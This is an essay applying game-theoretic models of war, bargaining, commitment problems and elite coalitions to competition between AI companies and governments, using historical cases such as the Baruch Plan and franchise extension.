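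Suppose A and B can either divide one unit of something or compete for it. If they compete, the winner takes all of it. A wins with probability *p*, and whoever wins, A loses *c*₁ and B loses *c*₂ by competing. A can expect *p* − *c*₁ from competing, so it will accept any larger share. B can expect 1 − *p* − *c*₂, so it will let A have any share smaller than *p* + *c*₂. The divisions between these limits form the *bargaining range*. If A would win with probability 0.6 and each side would lose 0.1 by competing, any share for A between 0.5 and 0.7 gives both sides more than they could expect from competing.

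The range of splits that both sides prefer to a contest is as wide as their two costs added together, so such a split exists whenever a contest costs something, even if one side is much stronger. But only the costs that the decision-makers feel count. Fearon mentions the case of leaders who enjoy the benefits of a war while soldiers and citizens bear the costs, but he sets it aside. In an AI race, much of the cost could fall on the public, which would narrow the range for the negotiators.

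### When both sides expect to win

The range of deals both parties would accept can disappear if they disagree about who would win. Suppose A puts its own chance at 0.8, and B thinks A's chance is only 0.4. A then demands at least 0.7. B expects to win with probability 0.6, so it demands at least 0.5. Their demands add up to at least 1.2 units, but there is only one unit to divide. If A's true chance is 0.6, any deal giving A between 0.5 and 0.7 would still be better for both than a contest, but at least one party would reject it.

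It is less obvious how two sensible parties could come to hold such beliefs. Fearon relies on an argument by the economist John Harsanyi that rational people with the same information should arrive at the same estimate. If their estimates differ, each must know something the other doesn't. They could share this information and find a deal, but Fearon argues that each has a reason to mislead the other. A party may get better terms by exaggerating its strength, and revealing its plans may make them useless.

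The 1904 war between Russia and Japan is one of James Fearon's examples. Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought his side had an even chance if it attacked immediately. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces in northeast Asia, and it knew how much its own untested army had improved. Japan offered several compromises, but the Tsar and his advisers saw no need to concede much to a country they considered weak. Japan could not correct them by announcing that its army was good, because the Russians would have had no reason to believe it.

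An AI company that expects to win because of an unpublished training method would have the same difficulty. To convince its rivals, it would have to show them the method, and it might then lose its lead.

Fearon shows that in his model, statements alone do not reduce the risk of war. If A demanded less whenever B claimed to be ready to fight, B would make that claim whether or not it was true, so A would learn nothing from it. In July 1914 the German secretary of state told his ambassador in London to expect "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Three days later, the Russian foreign minister warned Germany's ambassador to Russia that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Actions that a bluffing state would be less willing to take, such as mobilising troops, are more convincing, but they can themselves bring war closer.

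Parties can also end up in a contest when they agree about who would win. Suppose the original numbers hold, but A doesn't know what a contest would cost B. A thinks the cost is 0.3 with 60% probability and 0.1 with 40% probability. If A asks for 0.7, B will accept in either case. If A asks for 0.9, B will accept only if its cost is high, and otherwise A gets 0.5 from the contest. Asking for 0.9 gives A an average of 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74, which is more than 0.7, so A asks for 0.9 and accepts a 40% risk of a contest that neither side wants. If the contest also cost A 0.3, asking for 0.9 would give A an average of only 0.66, and A would ask for 0.7 instead.

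### Disagreement about the danger of AI

An AI race could also end with no winner. Suppose there is a 30% chance that racing destroys the prize for both sides, and that a deal avoids this danger. If A and B agree on that figure and on A's 0.6 chance of winning a race that ends safely, A expects 0.7 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.32 from racing, and B expects 0.18. Both would now accept any share for A between 0.32 and 0.82, so their shared belief in the danger has made the range two and a half times as wide.

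A shared fear of disaster can offset optimism about winning. The overconfident parties who wanted 1.2 units between them would want only 0.78 if both believed there was a 30% chance of disaster. A one-in-seven chance would be just enough to bring their combined demands down to one unit.

If only one side fears disaster, the range of acceptable deals widens in the other side's favor. Suppose A sees no danger, while B thinks a race has an even chance of ending in disaster. A still demands 0.5, but B now expects only 0.1 from racing, so it would let A have as much as 0.9. The added deals all favor A. A leader who fears AI therefore has a reason to hide that fear when bargaining with one who doesn't. Conversely, a company that warns loudly about AI may be sincere, or it may be exaggerating in the hope that its competitors will slow down, and they cannot easily tell which.

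It also matters whose AI a leader fears. Suppose A and B each believe that their own system would be safe and that only the other's would go wrong. Each then thinks disaster is possible only if it loses the race, an outcome the model already values at zero. Unless they think a rival's disaster would be much worse than a rival's victory, their demands don't fall, and the overconfident parties still want 1.2 units between them. The company heads whom Grace would like to phone each other all say that AI is dangerous, but they could still disagree about how dangerous it would be if they themselves won.

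Harsanyi's argument also looks weaker for AI than for war. Generals can study earlier wars, but nobody has experience of a race to build AI that surpasses people at nearly everything, and experts can read the same published evidence and come to very different conclusions. Fearon considers it entirely plausible that people reason differently about a complicated question, though he doesn't count this as a fully rational explanation of war. Disagreement that comes from different ways of reasoning can still prevent a deal, and sharing secrets won't remove it.

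More intelligent negotiators might not avoid this problem either. *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, an article from the Center on Long-Term Risk, argues that two very capable systems could start with different assumptions about each other. One might make a threat and expect to be believed, while the other assumes it is bluffing. Many starting assumptions are reasonable, and no rule of rationality determines which one to adopt.

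### Prizes that seem impossible to divide

A bargaining range is useful only if the parties can reach a point inside it. If A must have all of the prize or none, a share of 0.6 is not available. The dispute that led to the Franco-Prussian War was about which prince would take the Spanish throne, which could not be divided. Control of the first AI system that is far ahead of all others might also be impossible to divide.

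Fearon accepts the logic but finds it the least convincing of his explanations, because the party that gets the prize can compensate the other with money or concessions on another issue. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and in 1898 President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it. Parties can also draw lots. According to Fearon, Mafia bosses have used lotteries to allocate construction contracts among families instead of fighting over them. If a lottery gave A a 60% chance of the prize and B the remaining 40%, A would get 0.6 on average and B 0.4. A contest with the same odds would give them 0.5 and 0.3.

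*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's explanations to AI and agrees with him that indivisibility is a weak reason for conflict. AI also seems easier to share than a throne. Even if there were only one leading system, several parties could hold shares in the company that owned it, or divide the profits or the system's computing time. The post adds that winning would give a country less of a decisive advantage if the AI refused to help disempower other nations.

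Yet parties often don't use these options. Nobody seems to have proposed that the two candidates for the Spanish throne take turns, and Fearon thinks this would have violated too many conventions to be workable domestically. Voters might find it just as strange if their president drew lots with China for control of the most powerful technology in the world. The loser would also have to accept the result while it could still compete, which is a commitment problem.

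A lottery can also make agreement possible when one side likes risk. Fearon's guarantee that a suitable split exists depends on neither side liking risk for its own sake. Suppose A would rather have an even chance of everything than half for certain, and values a share *s* at *s*². The contest is worth 0.5 to A, so A needs a share of at least 0.707. B will concede only 0.7, so no split is acceptable to both. A lottery that gives A a 60% chance of the whole prize would satisfy both of them. Fearon doubts that many heads of state like risk this much, since such leaders would tend to gamble away their countries. Founders of technology companies might be more inclined that way.

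### Holding out for better terms

Parties who know everything relevant about each other may still fail to agree for a long time, because each is waiting for the other to give in.

Krasner's 1991 article *Global Communications and National Power* examined how states had handled broadcasting, the radio spectrum, telecommunications and satellite observation. He concluded that their main problem was disagreement over which point on the Pareto frontier to choose, rather than a prisoner's dilemma, and that their relative power largely decided the matter. States created common rules where none of them could get what it wanted alone. This was the case with radio frequencies, because two stations on the same frequency interfere with each other whoever owns them. The rules changed when power shifted. No common rules emerged where power was lopsided and states disagreed about basic principles, as they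 did over satellite observation.

AI could resemble either case. If an uncontrolled race endangers everyone equally, even the leading country needs the others to cooperate, much as it would over radio frequencies. But a leader that can get most of what it wants by going ahead alone has little reason to accept common rules.

*Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon, 1998) argues that states almost always face both disagreement over terms and the risk of cheating, so the two problems should not be treated as alternatives. States must settle the terms of a deal before they can start enforcing it. In Fearon's model, two states must first choose between two deals, each favoring a different state. Both suffer until one gives in, and then they play a repeated prisoner's dilemma under the chosen terms.

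In one of his examples, the better deal is worth 1 a year to a state, the worse deal is worth 0, and each state loses 5 a year while there is no deal. The states discount future benefits by 10% a year, so getting the better terms forever is worth 1/0.10, or 10, at the start. A state that waits a year instead of conceding today loses 5, so waiting is only just worthwhile if the other state concedes at a rate of 0.5 a year (0.5 × 10 = 5). The same is true for the other state, so together they average one concession a year, which gives a 63% chance of agreement within the first year.

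If the states discount the future by only 2% a year, the better terms are worth 50. Each state still loses 5 a year by waiting, so it is now willing to hold out even if the other concedes at a rate of only 0.1 a year.

| Discount rate per year | Value of getting the better terms | Average delay | Chance of agreement within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 1 year | 63% |
| 5% | 20 | 2 years | 39% |
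| 2% | 50 | 5 years | 18% |

These are the longest average delays the model allows, and in other equilibria one side gives in sooner or even at once. But the pattern goes against the usual lesson of repeated games, that patience helps cooperation. Patience does help once the parties have agreed. In Fearon's model, halving the discount rate doubles how long a violation could go undetected before cheating became worthwhile, but it also doubles the average wait for a deal.

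States also have more reason to hold out for better terms when an agreement will last longer, because they will benefit from those terms for longer. Fearon notes that states often agree quickly on joint action to stabilise a currency, while Russia and Japan have argued for decades about who owns the Kuril Islands. A six-month pause in AI development should therefore be easier to negotiate than a permanent treaty that fixed each country's position, since governments might care little about an unfair share that lasted only six months.

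States should settle sooner, however, when they lose more from delay. If each state lost 20 a year without a deal instead of 5, the average wait at a 10% discount rate would be only three months. Leaders who regarded the AI race as an emergency should therefore settle quickly, but those who expected it to become dangerous only later would have little reason to hurry now.

In another version of the model, each state knows how much it loses each year without a deal, but not how much the other loses. Fearon lets these losses lie anywhere between 1 and 2 a year. With a discount rate of 10%, a state that loses 2 a year gives in immediately. One that loses 1.5 holds out for up to about four years, and one that loses 1.2 for up to about eleven. The wait ends as soon as either state gives in, so on average it lasts about three years. A state with low losses has to prove this by waiting, because every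 state would claim that its losses are low.

The main weakness of both versions is that they allow only two deals, whereas real negotiators can split the difference. In models where negotiators can make any offer and know everything about each other, such as Rubinstein's, they usually agree at once. Fearon replies that standoffs can return when the parties are uncertain about each other, even if they can divide the gains however they like. He adds that a leader may find it hard to make a new offer, because that means winning over officials and interest groups at home. His model therefore shows only that patient parties may get stuck.

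### Stalemates in arms control and trade

The early Cold War is Fearon's main historical case. The arms race was expensive and both sides expected to be around for a long time, so on the usual theory they should have found a way to cooperate. One obstacle was that the Soviet Union refused inspections on its territory, which would have made a deal hard for either side to verify. Fearon thinks the dispute over terms mattered more. John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, expected the Soviets to give in first. He wrote in June 1955 that their economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that this gave the United States bargaining power that "should not be cheaply relinquished".

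Reconnaissance satellites later made compliance much easier to check. In the talks that led to the SALT I agreements of 1972, which limited missiles and missile defences, the main difficulty was deciding which missiles to count and how many each side could have.

The political scientist Matthew Evangelista argues instead that most American officials in the 1950s preferred an unlimited arms race to any agreement they could have reached with the Soviet Union, which would mean there was nothing to bargain over. The memo supports Fearon in the case of Dulles. But an opponent would have found it hard to tell a government holding out for better terms from one that wanted no agreement, and the same would be true of an AI company that rejected every proposal.

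Trade talks offer clearer evidence of waiting. In the Kennedy Round, tariff negotiations held in the 1960s, the parties made the decisive concessions just before the American government's authority to negotiate expired in 1967. In the later Uruguay Round, the United States and the European Community let similar deadlines pass while each waited for the other to back down on farm subsidies.

Such cases may make disputes over shares look more important than they are. Fearon points out that governments don't bargain seriously over terms if they expect the other side to cheat, so the negotiations available for study are mostly ones in which enforcement seemed possible. Hard bargaining over AI could therefore be an encouraging sign that governments think an agreement can be enforced. If they never argue over shares, it might be because they expect each other to cheat.

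Holding out is also riskier when there are more than two parties, because the others may go ahead without the holdout. France and Germany raised the possibility of proceeding without Britain when talks stalled over the Single European Act of 1986, which committed the European Community to completing its single market by the end of 1992. This threat would not work on an AI power whose absence would make the agreement pointless.

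### When both sides believe they are being fair

People who hold out may sincerely think they deserve what they are asking for. Economists who study lawsuits once explained costly trials as Fearon explains wars, by assuming the two sides know different things about the case. Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues tested what happens when both sides have the same information.

*Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995) reports an experiment in which pairs of students negotiated over a lawsuit based on a real Texas case, in which an injured motorcyclist had sued a driver for $100,000. Both students read the same 27 pages of evidence and knew that a judge had read it too and set an award. Each privately guessed the award, with a small bonus for being close, and wrote down what a neutral person would consider a fair settlement. The pair then had 30 minutes to agree. Delay cost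 both students real money, and if they did not settle, the judge's figure applied.

Half of the 94 pairs learned who was the plaintiff and who was the defendant before reading the evidence. In these pairs, the plaintiffs' guesses averaged about $18,600 higher than the defendants', and 28% of pairs failed to settle. Among the pairs who learned their roles only after reading, the gap was about $6,900 and only 6% failed to settle. Since nobody had private information about the case, the difference must have come from how people read the evidence once they knew which side they were on. Their guesses were probably sincere, because the other side never saw them and an inaccurate guess could mean losing the bonus.

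In a later experiment, the researchers asked some participants to list the weaknesses of their own case before negotiating. Only 4% of those pairs failed to settle, compared with 35% of pairs who made no list. The difference is large, but it is based on only 49 pairs.

We can't apply these percentages directly to governments or companies. The students were bargaining over a few dollars, for half an hour, with someone they might never deal with again. Governments have months and professional negotiators, and failure could do them far more harm. But the students had been assigned their sides at random only minutes earlier, and an official who has spent twenty years defending a country's interests, among colleagues who do the same, may be more biased than they were. The lawsuit also had a judge whose decision both sides had to accept, and no such judge exists for disputes over AI.

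Evidence from outside the laboratory suggests that experience doesn't eliminate the bias. Babcock, Loewenstein and Xianghong Wang asked leaders of teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania, who negotiate over salaries repeatedly and for real stakes, which other districts were comparable to their own. Average salaries were about $700 a year higher in the districts the unions listed than in those the boards listed, and strikes were more common where the two lists differed more. Something else may have caused both the strikes and the differing lists, so this is weaker evidence than the experiments. But governments would also be choosing a comparison if they argued over whether population or present capability should determine their share of computing power.

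Cultures may also differ in which offers they consider fair. In the *ultimatum game*, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and neither gets anything if the other refuses. Center on Long-Term Risk cites research by Joseph Henrich and colleagues in which the average offer among Western university students was usually between 42% and 48%, while averages in fifteen small-scale societies ranged from 25% to 57%. An offer that seems generous in one society could therefore seem insulting in another. Most studies in which people from different cultures played together found less cooperation, but this may simply be because people trust strangers less.

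Uncertainty about who would gain might make agreement easier. The same article argues that AI developers are unsure who would benefit from which arrangement, but can see that a conflict would be terrible for all of them. They might then accept any reasonable arrangement instead of fighting for the one best for them. This seems right for technical details whose effects nobody can foresee, but less plausible for a choice between freezing AI development and letting others catch up, since everyone can see whom each option would favor.

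### AI agents with different standards of fairness

Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues studied a similar problem using artificial agents that learned to play bargaining games by trial and error. One game was a repeated version of the lopsided game in which the first option gives one player 4 and the other 1, and the second gives each player 2. Some agents aimed for the highest total, which favors the first option, and others aimed to avoid inequality, which favors the second. The agents also punished partners who seemed uncooperative.

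Agents with the same standard generally cooperated. Those with different standards often failed to cooperate, even though all had learned to do so in some sense, because each treated the other's idea of cooperation as a violation. Cooperation improved considerably when the researchers built more flexible agents that could accept several standards.

However, flexible players can be exploited. In the lopsided game, if the second player will accept any standard, a stubborn first player can insist on the first option, which gives the second player 1 instead of 2. The second player can protect itself by being stubborn too, but two stubborn players with different standards get nothing. These were small agents in simple games, so we can infer little from them about how often modern AI systems would fail to agree. But the trade-off doesn't depend on how intelligent the players are, and human negotiators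 also face it. A government that announced it would accept any reasonable principle for sharing out computing power could expect the others to propose whichever one gave it the least.

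## Promises that lose their force when power shifts

Two parties can agree on what is fair, know everything relevant about each other, and still fail to make a deal because of a commitment problem. If one of them will be stronger later, it could then demand new terms, so the other has little reason to believe its promises about later years.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that commitment problems explain conflicts that missing information cannot. The two sides in a civil war usually learn each other's strength and resolve after a few years, yet of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years and 39 lasted at least ten. In Powell's other example, British leaders were unsure of Hitler's aims for years before 1939, but they became more willing to fight as they grew more certain of them. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary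 wrote that if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the east, he didn't see "any way of accommodating him".

### An offer too small to accept

Suppose two parties share a prize that yields 1 a year. With a discount factor of 0.9, the prize is worth 10 today. Fighting over it would destroy a fifth of its value, leaving 8 for the winner. The declining party would win a fight with probability 0.7 now, but only 0.2 from next year on. Fighting is therefore worth 5.6 to it now and 1.6 next year. For the rising party, fighting is worth 2.4 now and 6.4 next year.

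On today's figures, both parties would gain from a deal that gave the declining party 0.66 of the yield every year. The deal would be worth 6.6 to the declining party and 3.4 to the rising party, in each case 1 more than it could expect from fighting. But a year later the rising party could get 6.4 by fighting, so it would no longer settle for 3.4.

The rising party could try to make up for this by handing over all of this year's yield, which is worth 1. But nobody would believe its promise to accept less than 6.4 from later years. That leaves at most 3.6 for the declining party, worth 3.24 today. The best credible offer is therefore worth 4.24, so the declining party does better by fighting, which is worth 5.6.

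The declining party gets even 4.24 only if the rising party later keeps just 6.4 and gives up the rest. If the rising party makes all the later offers, it will concede only the 1.6 that the declining party could get by fighting next year, so today's offer is worth 1 + 0.9 × 1.6, or 2.44. The fight wastes 2 units that the parties could have shared, although neither has misjudged anything.

A slower shift makes agreement possible again. In the table, the declining party still wins with probability 0.7 now, so it needs at least 5.6.

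| Its chance of winning from next year on | Best credible offer | Offer if the rising party later bargains as hard as it can |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 4.24 | 2.44 |
| 0.40 | 5.68 | 3.88 |
| 0.50 | 6.40 | 4.60 |
| 0.65 | 7.48 | 5.68 |

If the chance fell by five percentage points a year for ten years, even a hard bargainer could secure peace by giving up about 0.92 of the first year's yield. It would end up with 4.4 in total, instead of the 2.4 it could expect from fighting now.

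Powell proves more generally that bargaining breaks down when the shift in power over one period is larger than the surplus. In the example, the surplus is 10 − 5.6 − 2.4 = 2. The rising party's prospects improve from 2.4 to 6.4, which is worth 5.76 today, so the shift is 5.76 − 2.4 = 3.36, which is larger than the surplus. When the shift is smaller than the surplus, agreement is possible, though the parties can still fail to reach it for other reasons.

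Patience makes agreement harder, as it did when two states held out for better terms, because patient parties care more about the later years, when the promise is worthless. If both parties valued next year at half as much as this year, the whole prize would be worth only 2, and fighting would be worth 1.12 to the declining party. That party would accept a deal instead, because this year's yield and the little it could get later would together be worth at least 1.16.

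Agreement is easier when fighting would destroy more. If fighting destroyed 30% of the prize instead of 20%, the best credible offer would be 4.96, just above the 4.9 the declining party could get by fighting. But if the rising party later bargained as hard as it could, the offer would be worth only 2.26. A shared fear of catastrophe therefore helps less when the declining party expects the rising party to exploit that fear.

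### How AI could speed up the shift

"Fighting" in this model can mean any costly action that secures a share before power changes hands, not only war. Powell mentions coups and attempts to protect a policy from future governments. Racing ahead with AI, sabotaging a rival's data centres or cutting off its supply of chips could all count as fighting.

Suppose a leading country considers a pause that would let a rival catch up. The rival may sincerely promise to share the benefits of AI if it later overtakes the leader, but the leader has to ask what would hold the rival to that promise. The same problem arises without a pause if the leader is about to pull away. The leader might offer the rival a permanent share, but Political Violence at Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains that this may not help, because even though both states would prefer such a guarantee to a war,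 they know it will be worthless once one of them dominates.

Ordinary economic growth rarely creates a problem this sharp. *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) describes large and rapid economic shifts as "exceedingly rare". A country whose economy grows 5% a year faster than its rival's takes about fourteen years to double in relative size, which leaves time to renegotiate in small steps. If AI caused a comparable change in power within a year, the stronger party could make only one year's payments before it lost its advantage or gained an overwhelming one.

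AI progress endangers cooperation when one party expects to keep an advance to itself for long enough to use it. Even a mistaken expectation of this kind could prevent a deal. Fast progress does not by itself shift the balance of power. If several countries improve their AI at the same rate, their relative power may hardly change.

An advantage in striking first creates a similar shift, because a party that keeps negotiating gives its opponent the chance to attack first. Suppose two equally matched parties dispute a prize worth 10, and the winner of a fight again gets 8. If each has a 65% chance of winning by attacking first, each can expect 5.2 from doing so, and no division of the prize gives both of them that much. If that chance were only 60%, each could expect 4.8, and an equal division would be better for both.

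Concessions can also change who is stronger. Powell discusses land such as the Golan Heights, which is valuable partly because it helps its owner win the next war. Fearon found that the parties in his model never fight if each small concession changes the balance of power only slightly, even though each concession invites another demand. They may fight when one more concession, such as handing over a mountain pass, would change the balance abruptly. Permission to buy AI chips could work in the same way. A few more chips might make little difference until the buyer has enough to automate AI research, and the seller might refuse to sell that many at any price.

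Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) object that existing accounts of commitment problems don't explain peace, which the historian Geoffrey Blainey wanted any explanation of war to do. The worked example has this weakness, because its fight ends with one side taking everything. Real wars often end in a settlement between parties who still can't make binding promises, and an AI race might also leave several rivals in place. The winner of an early round might then have to bargain again with mostly the same rivals, so racing would be worth less than it is in the example.

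### When peace costs a leader his job

So far this section has treated each side as a single actor, but governments and companies contain factions that also cannot hold each other to their promises. Powell shows that this can cause a war that neither country would want if it were internally united.

Suppose a country has a 60% chance of winning a war against another, and the war would destroy 20% of what they are fighting over. If the country were united, it would accept any share above 48%, and its opponent would concede up to 68%. But the country has two factions, and the one in power keeps 80% of what the country gets and leaves the rest to the other. The faction now in power has a 50% chance of keeping power in peacetime, but a 90% chance after a victory.

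In peacetime this faction can expect half of whatever the country gets. War is worth about 0.355 to it, so it will settle only if the country gets at least 0.71, which is more than the opponent will concede. The other faction would gladly promise it a larger share in exchange for peace, but would have no reason to keep that promise once in power.

Daron Acemoglu made the general argument in *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* (2003). The Coase theorem holds that people who can bargain freely and enforce their contracts will reach an efficient outcome, whoever starts with the property rights. A political version would imply that rulers never block a change that makes society richer, because the people who gain could always compensate them. Acemoglu argues that this fails because nobody outside the state can enforce a contract against whoever controls it. Rulers who keep their power can break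 a promise to use it well, and if they trade it for a pension, their successors can stop paying. A company head who agreed to let a public body take over advanced AI development would face the same risk.

*The Political Coase Theorem* (Galiani, Torrens and Yanguas, 2014) tested in an experiment how the ability to make binding promises affects cooperation. Players who could make more binding promises generally did better together, even when some could commit to more than others. But only large improvements in the ability to commit had a significant effect. Players also cooperated more than the theory predicted when they could commit to little, and less than predicted when they could commit to a lot. If governments behave similarly, making a treaty slightly harder to break might change very little, although some cooperation could survive without a treaty.

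### Groups whose members can expel each other

In *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008), Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin model a ruling group in which members who together hold enough of the group's power can expel the rest. Nobody can make a binding promise not to do it again, so before joining a plot, each member has to consider whether it would be expelled next.

Suppose the members of a group have nearly equal power, and some of them can expel the others if together they hold more than half of the total. A group of two is unstable because the slightly stronger member expels the other. A group of three is stable because, although any two could expel the third, the weaker of the two would then be expelled by the stronger, so it refuses to take part. Groups of four, five and six are unstable because three members can expel the rest and form a stable group. In a group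 of seven, three members are too weak to expel the other four, and any larger set that expelled the rest would itself be unstable. The stable sizes are therefore 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on, each being double the previous size plus one.

The exact sizes depend on the assumptions. If expelling members took two thirds of the power instead of half, the stable sizes would begin 1, 2, 4 and 7. These sizes don't apply directly to AI treaties, since states can't simply abolish one another. More generally, members may protect a rival because they would be in danger without it, and a newcomer can remove this protection.

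When power is unequal, the strongest member may be the one at risk of expulsion. Suppose three members have powers of 3, 4 and 5, and a fourth has 10. The fourth could dominate any smaller group that included it, so the other three expel it. They can do this because they hold 12 of the 22 units of power, and they would be stable without it because none of them has more than half of their combined power.

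Now suppose there are only the three members, and everyone expects the strongest to grow from 5 units to 8. It will then hold 8 of 15 units and can expel both of the others. Today those two hold 7 of 12 units, enough to expel it first. The member with 4 wants to do so, but the member with 3 knows that its partner would then expel it immediately. The weaker member will lose its place either way but keeps it a little longer by doing nothing, so the two fail to act even though both see the danger.

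### Why elites let an autocrat grow stronger

Many powerful people in politics have watched a leader become strong enough to destroy them. *Strong elites, weak resistance* (2026) calls dictators "notoriously untrustworthy allies" and examines why ruling coalitions that could push back often don't.

One possible answer is the free riding that Olson described, since each powerful insider can leave the risk of stopping a dictator to the others. Consistent with this, in dictatorships since 1946, military insiders have attempted fewer coups to replace the leader where the ruling party is strong, and party insiders have attempted fewer where the army is strong. But mutual distrust could produce the same pattern, since officers may hold back for fear that the party would side with the leader.

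Kaire (2022), in *Can't coalesce, can't constrain*, emphasises the second possibility. Earlier research had assumed that elites find it easier to coordinate as a dictator shares more power with them. Kaire argues that even widely shared power gives them little influence if they lack cohesion. For AI, this suggests that preventing a dangerous concentration of power depends not only on how many powerful people oppose it, but also on whether they would trust each other to act together in time.

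In *Self-Enforcing Power Dynamics*, Luo (2023) asks whether a ruler could ever hold back from taking more power without an outside enforcer. In his model, the opposition sometimes gets a chance to fight, and the ruler sometimes gets a chance to take more power. Physical factors such as military technology, geography and logistics limit how strong the ruler could become. If the opposition expects the ruler to become much stronger, it has a reason to fight early, as in Powell's model.

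When the physical limit is intermediate, the two sides can share power peacefully. The ruler grows only up to a permitted level because the opposition would fight if the ruler went further. Many levels can work, so the two sides also need to settle on one, and mutual suspicion can cause an avoidable conflict. When the limit is extremely high or low, the ruler cannot credibly hold back and power sharing fails.

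AI could plausibly raise this limit. If machines replaced enough of the soldiers and officials who might refuse an order, a ruler might come close to certain victory, at which point sharing power is impossible in Luo's model. Generals and ministers would then need to restrain the ruler before the machines were ready, while the ruler could still deny wanting such power.

Fear of what happens after losing power also keeps rulers from accepting limits. In Egorov and Sonin's model (*Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, 2023), a dictator who has repressed opponents is more likely to suffer repression if he falls, because the new leader sees him as a threat. His opponents might all be better off promising him a safe retirement, but he has little reason to believe them, so he becomes more desperate to stay in power.

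A dictator who fears losing power also has trouble getting good advice. A competent adviser can tell when the regime is vulnerable and could use that knowledge to help the opposition, while a less competent one stays loyal because he is unsure whether a betrayal would succeed. As the dictator's fear grows, he accepts worse advice in return for loyalty and makes worse decisions. Egorov and Sonin use this to explain how leaders with large staffs of experts can still start ruinous wars. Their later survey, *The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (2026), lists hiring loyalists for jobs that require competence as a common pattern in such regimes. If AI advisers were both competent and reliably loyal, they could remove this trade-off. A dictator would then get better warnings about a dangerous AI race, but he would also have less need for the human elites who might have restrained him.

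### Giving up the bomb first

The first attempt to put nuclear weapons under international control faced a commitment problem almost at once. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American representative on the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority to control dangerous nuclear activities worldwide. The United States would give up its bombs, but only in stages and after a system of inspection and punishment was working. No country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment.

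Five days later the Soviet representative, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Countries would first ban nuclear weapons and destroy their stocks within three months, and controls would follow. In December the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further because it needed Soviet consent.

The order of the steps mattered because whichever side acted first would have been exposed while it waited for the other. If the Soviet Union had opened its territory to inspectors first, it would have revealed its military secrets while the United States kept the only bombs, and the Americans might then have found a reason to stop before the last stage. If the United States had destroyed its bombs first, it would have lost its main source of leverage, and the Soviet Union could have refused inspections or built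 bombs in secret. In either case, the second side would have had less reason to keep its promise once the first had acted.

The order of the steps may not have decided the outcome. Stalin had already ordered an urgent effort to build a Soviet bomb, and he might have rejected any plan that stopped it. The veto and the intrusiveness of the inspections were also serious obstacles. A better order could have helped only if both governments preferred some form of international control to a race.

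Powell's theory also has to explain why the United States did not attack before its nuclear monopoly ended, since it could expect a large shift in power. War with the Soviet Union would have been extremely destructive, which made agreement or at least restraint more attractive. American officials also disagreed about how soon the shift would come. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the American bomb project, thought the Soviet Union might need as long as twenty years to build a bomb. It tested its first in August 1949. A government that expects a slow decline has less reason to fight, even if its forecast turns out to be wrong. In an AI race, a leader might hold back because it overestimated its lead, or attack because it underestimated it.

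### The vote as a binding promise

Some promises have survived a shift in power. Acemoglu and James Robinson argue in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000) that European elites gave poorer citizens the vote because they needed to make a believable promise. Elites could have offered money instead, but they could have stopped paying once the crowds went home. Britain's Reform Act of 1832 followed serious riots, and the prime minister, Earl Grey, told Parliament that he wanted reform to prevent revolution.

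A variation on the earlier numbers shows why votes might prevent a revolt when payments can't. Suppose citizens have an even chance of winning a revolt, which again destroys a fifth of a prize worth 10. Revolting is worth 4 to them, but they can organise a revolt in only one year out of ten on average. In calm years their rulers have no reason to share anything. Even if the rulers handed over that year's entire yield whenever a revolt threatened, citizens could expect only 1 now and 0.9 from all later threats, so they would revolt. If voting rights secured them half of the yield every year, they would have 5 and would not revolt. The rulers would also keep 5, more than the 4 they could expect from fighting.

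If citizens could threaten revolt more than one year in three, repeated payments would be enough and the rulers wouldn't need to share power. We should therefore expect citizens who rarely have leverage to get more lasting rights when they do have it. In *Collective Action and Representation in Autocracies* (2018), Paul Castañeda Dower and colleagues found evidence for this in the local assemblies that imperial Russia created in the 1860s. Peasants received less representation in districts where unrest had been more frequent.

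Other explanations for the extension of the franchise do not rely on fear. Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico argue that many members of Britain's elite wanted a larger electorate because politicians would then have to provide public services instead of favours to a few. If so, some of the elite gained directly from reform and needed no threat to accept it. Fear and the prospect of these gains could both have contributed to reform.

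Acemoglu and Robinson also have to assume that rulers could not take the vote back. Luo criticizes this assumption in their account and in later ones like it, which treat institutions as strong without explaining why. Courts and parliaments have no armies. Part of their strength may come from the state's dependence on its citizens, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken that dependence.

Suppose AI cuts the chance that a revolt succeeds from one half to one in twenty. The value of revolting to citizens then falls from 4 to 0.4, and rulers who cancelled the vote could prevent a revolt by leaving citizens 0.04 of the yield a year instead of 0.5. Citizens would still have the legal right to vote, but the threat of revolt that had deterred rulers from removing it would be almost gone.

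Elections might survive for other reasons. Members of the elite may need them to settle disputes with each other, and each may fear that whoever abolished elections would move against the others next. But this protection depends on a balance of power within the elite, which AI could upset. Citizens and today's weaker elites would have the most bargaining power before AI replaced them, but any deal they made would have to last after that, when they would have less power to enforce it. They would therefore need an enforcer that did not depend on their strength, perhaps AI itself.

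## Short-term power as a condition of long-term influence

Even a perfectly enforced agreement would not help a company that went bankrupt, or a government that lost a war, before the benefits arrived. Companies and governments therefore face a *survival constraint*, the need to keep enough power now to remain parties to the agreement later. Power can also win better terms in a negotiation, but an actor under a survival constraint would need power even if it had nothing to negotiate.

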